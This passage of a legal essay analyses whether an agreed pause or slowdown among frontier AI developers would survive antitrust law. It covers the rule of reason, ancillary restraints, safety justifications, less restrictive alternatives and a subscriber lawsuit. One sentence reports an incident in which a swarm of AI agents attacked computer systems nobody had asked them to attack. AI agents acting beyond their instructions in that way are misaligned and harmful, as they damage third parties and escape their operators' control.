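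A law student's note, Sweat, argues that *Deslandes v. McDonald's* directly contradicts *Polk Bros.*, which Judge Easterbrook also wrote. That overstates the conflict, because both opinions ask whether the restraint helped the joint business produce more. The court in *Polk Bros.* had findings of fact from a hearing, while McDonald's wanted to win on the wording of the complaint. Easterbrook's tone did change. In 1985 he warned courts against condemning restraints too quickly, and in 2023 he warned them against excusing restraints too quickly.

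The battery makers' ban covers far more engineers than the laboratory employs, so its legality may depend on the circuit. In the Sixth Circuit, the firms could probably get the ban judged under the rule of reason by pointing to the danger of poaching. The Ninth Circuit might well apply the same standard, since the firms needed some protection and made the promise when they set up the laboratory. In the Seventh Circuit, they would have to explain how a ban on hiring an engineer from an unrelated department helps them develop the new battery cell. If they couldn't, the engineer might win without defining a market.

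### A pause with nothing to support

Suppose three frontier developers agree to stop all training above a set size for six months. They share no laboratory, staff or test results, and each continues to sell its existing models. Their agreement matches the example in *Polk Bros.* of people who meet one day and decide not to compete. Even under the Sixth Circuit's lenient approach to ancillary restraints, the developers would need a joint venture to which the halt could contribute, and they have none.

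If the halt does not support a collaboration, a court could treat it as a naked limit on output. The Supreme Court said in *Board of Regents* that such agreements are ordinarily illegal per se because they are so likely to be anticompetitive. Under that rule, the developers could not defend the halt by showing that it was short, and the plaintiffs would not need to propose a narrower one. An evaluation-triggered limit would restrain the developers less often, but it would have the same problem if it also supported no collaboration.

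They might reply that pausing together is itself the collaboration. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists a developmental pause among the ways AI companies could work together on safety, alongside joint testing and incident sharing. But Bork's test in *Rothery* requires a separate legitimate transaction, and a restraint can't be ancillary to itself. Adding inspectors to check that everyone has stopped would not help much, because their work would exist only to enforce the halt, much as price-fixing cartels check on their members. Felstead points out that commitments, notices, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but also help to prove that the companies made an agreement.

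### What joint testing could justify

Developers are in a stronger position if they have a real testing or research programme. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's public models, and they did not need to limit training to do so. A deeper programme might give testers access to unreleased models and pool the questions the companies use to test for dangerous capabilities. The federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on competitor collaborations in 2024, so the companies would have to judge from the cases which restraints such a programme could justify.

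Some restraints are easy to defend. Testers could promise not to use what they learn about a rival's unreleased model to build their own, since few companies would let rivals test their models without that promise. All the members could agree not to train on the shared test questions, because a model trained on them will score well whatever its ability. A developer might also promise not to release a model until the agreed tests on it are complete. That promise needs more explanation because it delays a product, but it ends when the tests do and applies only to models in the programme.

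A six-month halt to all large training runs is much harder to connect to the testing, because one team can test a finished model while another trains the next one. If the tests take three weeks, the developers would have to explain why the halt lasts six months. If the programme studies biological weapons risks in general-purpose models, they would have to explain why the halt covers a large model trained only to forecast the weather. These questions parallel the ones about North Dakota and the six months, and a court that follows *Deslandes* would expect answers based on what the programme needs.

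The developers' best argument comes from *Aya*, a decision of the Ninth Circuit, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters. They could argue that no company would lend its best researchers to a joint programme, or reveal its models' weaknesses, if its rivals could use the time to pull ahead. AMN made a similar argument about sharing work with a competitor, and won. But AMN's clause protected it against losing the recruiters and nurses whom the collaboration exposed to poaching. A general halt would protect each developer from competition that has little to do with the programme. If a company's reluctance to join were enough, any group of rivals could justify a limit on output by attaching a small research project to it and saying that nobody would take part otherwise.

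Narrower halts could qualify as reasonably necessary. If joint researchers find that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, they may need its developer to stop changing it while they study the problem, because results from one version may not hold for the next. That is a reason to freeze the model under study, and possibly a second company's model if the programme is examining that one too. It doesn't explain why a third company, whose models nobody is studying, should stop work. A pause can therefore support a joint programme, but it would probably be much smaller than advocates of a pause want.

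### Whether novelty would protect the developers

All this assumes that a court would apply the per se rule to an AI pause, and it might not. *Alston* reserves the rule for restraints that courts know well, and no court has much experience with competitors who stop work because they fear their own product. Felstead notes that courts have sometimes declined to apply the rule even to limits on output because they lacked such experience. Defendants can also find some help in *Deslandes*, where Easterbrook wrote that the case raises "complex questions". Shearman & Sterling's *New Seventh Circuit Decision Brings Increased Risk for No-Hire, Non-Solicitation Clauses* (2023) suggests that, if so, such clauses are too complicated for the per se rule.

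The argument has force, but case law limits it. In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that the per se rule needs a new justification for each industry. A plaintiff would say that courts have seen agreements to limit output for more than a century and that only the product is new. In the McDonald's case, according to the law firm Perkins Coie, the trial judge refused to apply even quick-look review, partly because he had too little experience with no-hire clauses in franchise agreements, yet the Seventh Circuit revived the per se claim.

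The argument that courts lack experience with a restraint has usually been more persuasive when the competitors were also working together. In *Board of Regents*, the Justice Department argued against per se condemnation by citing both the courts' inexperience with the NCAA's television rules and the colleges' legitimate cooperative relationship. Developers with a serious joint testing programme could make both arguments. If they had agreed only to stop training, they could argue only inexperience, and would have to persuade the judge that their reason for promising to produce less made the promise a new kind of agreement.

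Felstead suggests a possible middle course, in which each developer contracts separately with the same outside auditor, who tests every model and tells all the developers to pause when one fails. He thinks independent tests that leave the auditor no discretion could support an argument for applying the rule of reason, by analogy with industries where competitors must coordinate for the product to exist. The analogy is weaker than it seems, because football teams can't play a game until they agree on the rules, whereas the developers have been training and selling models for years without agreeing when to stop.

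## Stating the restraint and the aim it serves

If a court applied the rule of reason to an AI pause and the plaintiffs proved harm, the developers would have to name a benefit and prove it. Their choice of benefit would settle much of the later argument about alternatives, because a narrower agreement counts as an alternative only if it achieves that benefit. For example, if the developers proved that a pause gives safety researchers more time, a rule that keeps dangerous models off the market might not qualify.

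The developers also have to state the aim separately from the restraint, by explaining what slower progress is for. If they described the aim as slowing AI down, every narrower agreement would fail by definition, because it would slow AI down less. The NCAA tried something similar when it made unpaid players part of the definition of its product, and the Supreme Court did not allow it.

### A narrow aim and a broad one

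In the earlier example, three developers agree to stop all training above a set size for six months. Their lawyers could state the aim narrowly, as preventing the release of any model that can help make a biological weapon until it has safeguards against that use. A plaintiff could easily answer that the developers could keep training, test each finished model and hold back any that failed. Customers would lose only those models, and only until the safeguards were ready. The halt also stops work on models that could never help make a weapon, which does not serve the aim.

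The lawyers could instead say that the aim is more time for safety research before models become much more capable. Testing before release is then a poor alternative, because the developers would keep training stronger models in private while the researchers fell further behind. The plaintiff might propose that the developers keep training but spend more on safety research. She would have to prove that the extra spending can make up for the lost time, and she might fail if the important experiments take months however many people work on them. A three-month halt would not obviously be enough either, since it would give the researchers half as long.

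A broad aim makes a broad restraint easier to defend at the third step, but the aim itself is harder to prove at the second. Extra time is a benefit only if someone uses it well, so a judge would want to know what research the six months would allow, who would do it and why the results would make models safer. To prove the narrow aim, the developers might need only the test results for one model and a description of the missing safeguards. But they can't prove the narrow aim and then defend the halt as if they had proved the broad one, because under *Alston* the court compares the alternative with the proven benefit.

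### What Anthropic proposed in 2026

Anthropic's public proposals contain both kinds of aim. In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, an arm of the company, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds its own successors. In the essay's central sentence, quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* (2026), the Institute called for an option to slow or pause development "to enable societal structures and alignment research to keep up". Alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. This aim is very broad. A court could perhaps assess whether a research programme had made progress, but nobody could tell it when societal structures had caught up.

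The Institute described the restraint more exactly. As Felstead recounts, it expected that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted the terms of any pause to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides.

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something milder, which he said did not mean halting training or technical progress. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing means companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. That is close to a narrow aim. But he also argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would let researchers greatly reduce the risk, and that society needs more time for public debate. If the case depended on his essay, the plaintiffs would quote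 the first passage to argue that the aim is narrow, and the developers would quote the second to argue that the aim includes gaining time.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, governments, including authoritarian ones, would coordinate. Amodei acknowledged that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult and would need government support.

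An aim can also be too narrow. One of the events that had changed Amodei's mind was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. His other worry, that AI is speeding up AI development, concerns work that developers do before they release anything. An aim that covered only releases would leave out both dangers. A developer worried about them could say that nobody should continue training a model with a given capability, or use it internally, without specified safeguards. This aim is still specific, but testing finished models before release would no longer achieve it.

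At the end of November Amodei turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out five principles for a law. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and let evaluators work inside the company. The law would also limit how quickly AI could take over the work of improving itself, and would pace frontier development more generally. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own, and delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

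The proposals differ in who would act, and therefore in whether section 1 applies.

| Proposal | Who would act | Agreement between developers? |
|---|---|---|
| June: pause if others verifiably pause | Developers at or near the frontier | Yes, if they commit to one another |
| September: embedded evaluators | Anthropic | No |
| September: common standards and limits on the rate of progress | Developers in democratic countries, with government support | Yes, unless a law imposes the limits |
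| November: five principles for legislation | Congress | No |
| November: 14-day wait and delayed pretraining | Anthropic | No |

Felstead writes that the antitrust problem would largely disappear if Congress ordered developers to stop at a specified capability, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Companies may also lobby together for such a law. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court has held that the Sherman Act does not reach joint efforts to persuade the government to pass a law, even one that would hurt competitors. That protection covers only the request, so if four developers ask Congress for a 60-day wait and agree to observe it until Congress acts, a plaintiff can still challenge the agreement.

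The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days may help explain why the developers want an agreement or a law, because a company that waits alone lets its rivals catch up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the documents for Anthropic's stock offering in October as saying that any pacing beyond embedded evaluators had to be industry-wide. A month later, however, Anthropic took some further steps alone. A plaintiff would cite those steps as evidence that developers can slow down without an agreement, and the developers would answer that 14 days is too short.

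Some critics think two weeks is too short. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international deal. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate with China. A 60-day wait would not make the risk very small, so it would not be a less restrictive alternative to a pause with that aim. But a pause among American companies would not achieve the aim either unless the negotiations succeeded, so developers who adopted it in court would have trouble at the second step.

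### The lawsuit over the September essay

Six days after Amodei's September essay appeared, four paying subscribers to Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the Northern District of California over an alleged agreement to slow down. In the case, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they want to represent a nationwide class of paying subscribers, who they say will get less value from their subscriptions if the products improve more slowly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they are asking for a jury trial, an injunction and treble damages, which are three times the loss they prove.

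The plaintiffs base their case on public statements. They cite one from July in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. They treat Amodei's September 12 essay as an offer. Huamani reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis responded favorably in public the same day. The plaintiffs treat those responses as acceptance.

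The plaintiffs also emphasize what the executives said about antitrust law. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to Stan, the plaintiffs argue that the companies recognized the antitrust risk and went ahead anyway. The complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses.

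This evidence shows that the companies talked and that their leaders liked the idea of going slower, but it is weaker evidence that they promised each other anything. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, because rivals often make similar decisions independently. Several weeks of private meetings help the *Buist* plaintiffs meet that requirement, but the companies could have spent those weeks discussing tests and incident reports without limiting anyone's progress. Altman's statement is also ambiguous, because he was welcoming a federal framework of "consistent safety requirements" when he said OpenAI would start work without an exemption. Lehane did not mention SpaceXAI, so the case against that company seems to rest more heavily on Musk's public response.

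Even if the companies did agree, the alleged restraint is vague. A promise to improve products more slowly has no obvious threshold, start date or end date, so a court can't easily decide whether an alternative would be substantially less restrictive. The vagueness also makes the harm hard to measure. An expert for the plaintiffs would have to estimate how much better each chatbot would have become without the agreement and what that improvement would have been worth to a paying user.

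The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, and they do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They probably don't need to allege fakery under existing law, because a sincere motive does not excuse an agreement that a court would otherwise condemn. Press coverage through early December 2026 described no ruling in the case.

### Requests for an exemption

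Congress could protect a pause by exempting it from the antitrust laws. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This exemption would cover much more than the waiver Amodei described in September, which would have covered some conversations about safety.

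The administration was hostile. It objected that the leading companies wanted protection from competition, or "moat-digging", business slang for building barriers that keep rivals out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for safety regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits. President Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Huamani reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate under an exemption.

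Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable but not conclusive. A developer could ask for both a law and permission to coordinate until the law is in place because it honestly fears its rivals will cut corners, or because it wants to protect its lead.

Many antitrust specialists oppose an exemption for less political reasons. Most of the experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected one, though several wanted the agencies to issue guidance. One contributor cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another worried that technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete.

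The administration did support some safety measures. Amodei writes that a White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps like his embedded evaluators across the industry. Such support would not make a pause legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up gasoline prices argued that federal officials had known of and approved their buying programs. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave no immunity, because immunity could come only through the method Congress had laid down. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could also sue over a pause even if federal agencies tolerated it. Without an exemption, the developers would have to persuade a court that safety is the kind of benefit antitrust law recognizes.

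### The engineers, the dentists and the NCAA

The main obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade its roughly 69,000 members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The client could reject the fee and start again with someone else, but could not compare prices first. The society argued that price competition would push engineers to offer deceptively low bids and then do careless work, endangering the public.

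The trial judge rejected this defense without deciding whether competition would make buildings and bridges less safe. The Supreme Court held that he did not need to look into the facts. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the rule of reason does not support a defense "based on the assumption that competition ...". The Sherman Act reflects Congress's judgment that competition produces better goods and services as well as lower prices. Stevens added that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services "would be tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

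The case is important for AI developers because the facts didn't matter to its outcome. A court that followed it strictly would not let the developers present evidence that a race between them would end in disaster, however strong that evidence was. Their basic argument for a joint pause also resembles the engineers' argument for hiding prices. Each developer says it would be more careful if it weren't afraid of losing business to the others.

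Stevens wrote, however, that ethical rules can regulate and promote competition, and that the society could ask the trial judge to allow a guideline "more closely confined to the legitimate objective of preventing deceptively low bids". The Court therefore accepted the society's narrow aim of stopping deception, although it had rejected its broad aim of protecting the public from competition. A rule against misleading bids would help clients compare engineers, whereas the ban prevented them from comparing prices at all.

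In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers, who wanted to use them to check whether treatment was necessary. The dentists said that X-rays alone were a poor basis for diagnosis, and that insurers who relied on them might refuse to pay for care patients needed. Justice Byron White, writing for a unanimous Court, saw this as a claim that customers given the information they wanted would make dangerous choices. He rejected it as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the phrase Stevens had used about the engineers.

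White also considered the evidence, however, and wrote that even if concern for patient care could sometimes justify such a restraint, the Federal Trade Commission had good grounds to find that careful use of X-rays did not lead to bad dentistry. This gives a defendant slightly more hope than the engineers' case does, because a court that had firmly ruled out safety as a justification would not need to ask whether the danger was real.

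In *Alston*, the Supreme Court again took the stricter view and rejected the NCAA's suggestion that its rules deserved special treatment because they served higher education. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the Court had regularly refused such requests from defendants whose restraints supposedly served "uniquely important social objectives beyond enhancing competition". He cited the rulings against the engineers and against a group of Washington lawyers who had refused court-appointed cases for poor defendants until the city paid more. He wrote that if the NCAA thought its industry was special, it should take that argument to Congress.

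The opinions reject the argument that the public would be safer with less competition, but a safety measure may still be justified if it makes a product better, helps customers judge it or makes a useful collaboration possible. The developers would have to show that a pause does one of these things, and each of their likely arguments supports a different kind of restraint.

### Safety as quality

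A safer product is often a better one, and courts count better products as a procompetitive benefit. In *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023), the Ninth Circuit considered Apple's rule that iPhone users could get apps only through its own store. Apple said the rule improved security and privacy. The court accepted this as a procompetitive benefit because customers wanted those features, which also distinguished iPhones from Android phones. Epic's own chief executive had testified that he bought an iPhone partly for its security and privacy.

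The decision helps AI developers show that safety can be part of what customers pay for. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its accounts, for example, wants one that will not move money without permission. But Apple was setting rules for its own platform, and one benefit the court recognized was that customers could choose between a more closed system and a more open one. If every leading developer adopts the same limit, customers lose that choice. Amodei describes competition in safety as a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copied Anthropic's responsible practices after job candidates told them those practices were why they had chosen Anthropic. He also thinks commercial pressure pushes companies away from safety, but a plaintiff would quote his description of the race to show that the market already rewards it.

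The quality argument is stronger when customers can't judge safety for themselves. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court considered a dentists' association's limits on advertising about discounts and quality. Patients find it hard to compare dentists, so the Court thought that restrictions on misleading claims might help competition, and it required a fuller inquiry before the limits could be condemned. AI customers have a similar problem. A hospital can't easily find out whether a model will leak patient records, and it may refuse to buy any model if it can't identify the reliable ones. Developers who agreed on a common test could make hospitals more willing to buy.

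That would be a good defense of a common test with published results. To defend a pause, the developers would also have to explain why customers shouldn't be free to read the results and buy the model anyway. White wrote that the dentists could not decide what information their customers needed, and a plaintiff would argue that AI developers likewise can't decide which products a hospital should want.

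Courts also recognize the value of private safety standards but worry about who writes them. *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a private association's widely used electrical code. Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects wiring, recruited people to join the association and vote against approving plastic conduit, which was cheaper to install. They won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court refused to treat their campaign as protected lobbying, but said that private safety standards can benefit competition when they rest on objective expert judgment and fair procedures. A standard for AI models could meet that description, but courts would find it harder to accept one that let the four largest sellers decide together when a fifth may train a model.

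A lower court has gone further toward accepting social benefits. The Ivy League universities and MIT agreed to give financial aid only to students who needed it, and to calculate each admitted student's need jointly so that they would not bid against one another. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), the Third Circuit told the trial judge to consider whether the agreement had widened students' choices by letting more poor students attend. The court distinguished the engineers' case because the universities claimed to improve access to their product and give more people a choice of colleges. This is probably the most useful appellate decision for a defendant with a social aim. But the universities were nonprofits giving away money, which the court thought made the effect of their agreement less certain. AI developers, by contrast, sell subscriptions, and a pause would give fewer people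 access to new models.

### Free riding on safety spending

Courts regularly accept preventing free riding as a benefit, as they did when Atlas Van Lines stopped its agents from using its equipment for their own business. Safety research creates a similar problem. A company may spend millions of dollars learning how to detect deception in a model, publish the method, and see a rival use it without paying. Amodei counts on companies to adopt one another's published safety innovations. If companies all wait for someone else to do the research, customers may get less of it than they would pay for.

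This is a real benefit, but the developers could achieve it by sharing the cost. They could fund a joint laboratory or license their methods to one another, and nobody would have to stop training. A company that trains faster than a careful rival is competing for that rival's customers, which is the conduct section 1 is meant to protect, and is not using the rival's safety work.

The developers have a stronger argument about reputation. If one company's AI agents caused a serious accident, customers might lose confidence in every company's agents. A careless developer would rely partly on trust that more careful developers had paid to build, while risking damage that all of them would share. This is closer to Atlas's problem, because Atlas risked paying for its agents' mistakes.

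To prove that an incident at one company reduces demand for other companies' products, the developers would need better evidence than the NCAA had about fans. They could show, for example, that after such an incident, businesses canceled contracts with other companies whose products had worked properly. That evidence would support minimum safeguards for products that could damage the whole industry's reputation, but it would not obviously support a halt by a company that already had those safeguards.

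### Harm to people outside the market

Many of the dangers that developers describe would fall on people who never bought their products. A person killed with a biological weapon probably did not subscribe to the model that was used to help make it, and the customer who used the model may have been satisfied with it. Product quality, as customers judge it, therefore does not reflect this kind of harm. Customer trust reflects it only to the extent that other customers react to the news.

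Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different in kind, because its risks are catastrophic, spread widely and fall largely on people outside any transaction. He thinks a court might look more favorably on a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails an evaluation. The distinction also has a good economic argument behind it. Stevens relied on Congress's judgment that competition produces better goods, and that judgment is most convincing when the buyer bears the consequences of a bad choice. Sellers compete to please their customers, so they have much less reason to protect anyone else.

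But the engineers could have made the same argument. People who drive across a bridge did not hire its designer, and the society's defense expressly concerned public safety. Steelmakers likewise could not justify an agreement to produce less steel by arguing that their pollution makes outsiders ill. Courts leave such problems to legislatures and regulators, who can decide how much output to give up and answer to the public for the decision. If four companies decide instead, they choose how much safety everyone else gets and may earn higher profits from the reduced competition.

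The scale of the danger might still affect a judge. An AI disaster might kill millions of people before Congress could respond, far more than a bridge collapse caused by an engineer's mistake. No Supreme Court decision on a private restraint has involved evidence of a threat that large and immediate. If evaluators found a model that gave working instructions for a dangerous virus, and its developer agreed with two others to hold back similar models for three weeks, a judge would be reluctant to order an immediate release. She has some discretion over injunctions and might refuse one while the companies fixed the problem. The companies could still face a claim for damages, and her decision would give little support to a six-month halt based on a general fear of what future models might do.

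One of the Chamber's contributors also warns that if courts let a benefit unrelated to competition justify a restraint, other defendants will ask them to consider whatever social or economic aims are popular at the time. A judge who accepted safety as a justification would need a principle for refusing, say, an agreement to slow AI down to protect jobs. The judge could rely on the size of the danger, but would then have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, on which AI experts disagree enormously.

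### Benefits in another market

The developers might try to bring outsiders back into the analysis by pointing to benefits in other markets. If a pause made AI agents less likely to attack hospitals' computers, hospitals would save money on security and could treat more patients. This is an economic benefit, but it arises in health care, while the harm falls on people who pay for AI subscriptions.

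*Alston* left open whether such a benefit counts, and the federal appeals courts have not agreed on an answer. Judge Easterbrook came close to answering in the McDonald's case, where he objected that the trial judge had treated a gain for diners as an excuse for holding down workers' pay. He cited *Alston* for the point that antitrust law also protects workers. *Alston* supports that point, but it does not follow that courts can't weigh a benefit for consumers against the harm to workers. The Ninth Circuit, which would hear any appeal in *Buist*, weighed fans' interests against athletes' pay when it decided *Alston*, and it left the general question open in *Epic*.

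An AI pause would be a difficult case even for a court willing to look across markets. In *Alston*, the colleges competed for athletes in one market and for viewers in the other, and the athletes produced what the viewers watched, so a court could at least see how one set of rules affected both. AI developers do not sell hospital care, and a pause would affect almost every market that uses computers. Some markets would gain from fewer attacks, while others would lose because better models arrived later. A drug company might find a treatment six months later because of the pause, and its patients are outsiders too. A court that counts the hospitals' savings in favor of the pause should probably also count the patients' losses against it.

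The developers could avoid much of this difficulty by proving a benefit to subscribers. A temporary hold on an agent that deletes its customers' files protects the people who would otherwise use it, so the harm and the benefit arise in the same market. A court could then compare the hold with a warning to customers or a version of the agent that can't delete anything. This aim would give the developers a better chance of getting past the second step, but it is too narrow to justify stopping all large training runs.

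## Proving a substantially less restrictive alternative

Once defendants have proved a benefit, however modest, the plaintiff has to describe a different arrangement and prove that it would achieve the same benefit. Showing that the defendants went further than they needed to is not enough. The battery engineer won because she could say which 60 people the laboratory had to protect and for how long, and could point to a venture where a similar clause had worked.

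### Where the requirements come from

The Supreme Court has set two requirements that bind every federal court. Under *American Express*, the alternative must be a less anticompetitive means that could reasonably achieve the benefit, and under *Alston*, it must be substantially less restrictive. The Ninth Circuit's *O'Bannon v. NCAA* (2015) also requires the alternative to be "virtually as effective" as the existing rule and not to increase costs significantly. The court took both phrases from a 2001 case about a hospital's limits on which doctors could perform caesarean sections. It used them again in *In re NCAA Athletic Grant-in-Aid Cap Antitrust Litig* (2020), the decision that the Supreme Court affirmed in *Alston*. The Supreme Court did not adopt either phrase, so courts outside the Ninth Circuit are free to require less. The developers could rely on both in *Buist*, the subscribers'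 lawsuit, because it is in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit.

| What the plaintiff must show | Where the requirement comes from |
|---|---|
| The alternative restrains competition substantially less | Supreme Court, in *Alston* |
| It could reasonably achieve the benefit that the defendants proved | Supreme Court, in *American Express* |
| It would be virtually as effective as the existing restraint | Ninth Circuit |
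| It would not cost significantly more | Ninth Circuit |
| It is specific enough for a court to judge | The plaintiff's burden of proof, and in practice the rules on injunctions |

The Supreme Court has never listed the last requirement separately, but a plaintiff can hardly avoid it, because she can't prove that an arrangement would work without saying what it is. If she wants an injunction, the federal rules of procedure also require the judge to state its terms specifically and to describe in reasonable detail what the defendants must or must not do. A proposal to "find a gentler way to protect the laboratory" is too vague for such an order.

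Courts disagree most about cost. Epic Games (2023) asked the Supreme Court to review its loss to Apple, saying that the circuits were divided on the test. It wanted the Court to decide whether an alternative must be "free from additional costs to the defendant", but the Court declined to hear the case. Epic somewhat overstated the Ninth Circuit's rule, under which only a significant increase in cost defeats an alternative. The battery makers could keep a list of 60 protected employees for almost nothing. But suppose the engineer had proposed dividing the laboratory into sealed sections, so that nobody learned enough to be worth poaching. If that added $40 million to a $200 million project, she would probably lose in the Ninth Circuit even if the sections worked perfectly. In another circuit she could argue that the firms would have built the laboratory anyway, so the extra expense would not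 eliminate the proven benefit.

In *O'Bannon*, the Ninth Circuit also required a "strong evidentiary showing" that the alternative was viable, because the plaintiffs bore the burden and because the Supreme Court had said in *Board of Regents* that the NCAA needed "ample latitude" to run college sports. AI developers could use only the first reason, because no court has said they need such latitude.

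### Why scholarships passed and $5,000 failed

Ed O'Bannon, a former college basketball player, sued because the NCAA's rules kept players from earning anything when video games and broadcasts used their names and likenesses. The judge, who later tried *Alston*, found that the rules helped to a limited extent to keep college sports popular and to involve athletes in their colleges' academic life. She also found two less restrictive alternatives. The NCAA could let colleges offer scholarships up to the full cost of attendance, and it could let them set aside up to $5,000 a year for each athlete to collect later. The Ninth Circuit unanimously accepted the larger scholarships but rejected the deferred pay 2–1.

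The NCAA's scholarship cap had covered tuition, fees, room, board and required books. *How Not to Apply the Rule of Reason*, a law review critique of the decision, explains that the full cost of attendance typically added a few thousand dollars for things like transportation and supplies. The NCAA's president testified that paying these costs would not violate amateurism, because the money would cover legitimate expenses of going to college, and other NCAA witnesses agreed. No evidence suggested that fans would mind. By the time of the appeal, the NCAA had already started to allow the larger scholarships, so it had little basis for objecting to the cost. The Ninth Circuit called the old cap "patently and inexplicably stricter than is necessary", the phrase that Justice Gorsuch later relied on in *Alston*.

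The evidence for the $5,000 payments was much thinner. As far as the appeals court could tell, the figure came from one remark by Neal Pilson, a former CBS executive who testified for the NCAA. When the athletes' lawyer pressed him to say how much pay would be too much, he answered that "a million dollars would trouble me and $5,000 wouldn't". The trial judge had also relied on a survey in which payments of $200,000 a year put people off more than payments of $20,000. The majority objected that this evidence compared small payments with large ones, when the athletes needed to compare small payments with the existing rule of no payments. The athletes had the burden of proving that $5,000 wouldn't drive fans away. The majority also noted that the trial judge had made no findings about whether the payments would significantly raise the colleges' costs.

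Chief Judge Sidney Thomas dissented on this point. He counted at least four experts, three of them the NCAA's, whose testimony supported the trial judge, and he thought appeals judges should not reweigh it. An appeals court is supposed to accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong. Thomas also said the majority had judged the alternative by the wrong standard. The majority had written that not paying athletes "is precisely what makes them amateurs", so any cash payment would fail by definition. Thomas replied that amateurism mattered only to the extent that fans cared about it.

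Thomas was right to judge an alternative by its effect on fans' interest, since that was the proven benefit it had to achieve. *Alston* later refused to let the NCAA protect a restraint by calling it part of the product. But the majority's criticism of the survey holds even without its definition of an amateur, because finding that people dislike $200,000 payments more than $20,000 payments doesn't show whether they would notice $5,000 payments.

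A plaintiff challenging an AI pause could easily make the same mistake. Suppose she proposes an evaluation-triggered limit and proves that a strict test catches more of the dangerous models than a lenient one does. Her proof compares two versions of her own alternative, but it doesn't show whether either protects people as well as the pause does.

The larger scholarships also helped the plaintiffs in *Alston*, because their economist could show what had happened to revenue after the increase. The plaintiffs in *O'Bannon* had to predict how fans would react to more generous rules.

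### Epic's unfinished proposal

In the Ninth Circuit's *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple, Inc.* (2023), Apple had proved that letting iPhone users get apps only through its own store improved security and privacy. Epic proposed that Apple instead use notarization, a process it already used for Mac programs. A Mac developer can send a program to Apple, which scans it for malicious code and approves it. The developer can then distribute the program through its own website or another company's store.

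The trial judge found that Epic had not proved this would work as well, and the appeals court saw no clear error. Notarization on the Mac relied on an automatic scan, whereas Apple also had people review iPhone apps. A scan can find known malicious code but is less likely to catch an honest-looking app that tricks its users into giving away their data. Epic replied that Apple could add human review to notarization, but Epic had not shown how that review would operate outside Apple's store. Apple had also established a second benefit, which was being paid for developers' use of its technology. Apple collected its commission through the store, so it would need another way to charge developers who sold their apps elsewhere, and Epic hadn't worked one out.

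The American Antitrust Institute, which favors strong antitrust enforcement, calls the standard "relatively onerous" in *A Mixed Bag for Antitrust Enforcement in the Tech Space* and points out that Epic lost even though Apple already used notarization on its computers. The complaint is fair, because a company's own product is about the best evidence of feasibility a plaintiff could hope for. But the Mac did not show that notarization was as secure as the App Store, and Apple's head of software had testified that the company considered the amount of malware on Macs unacceptable.

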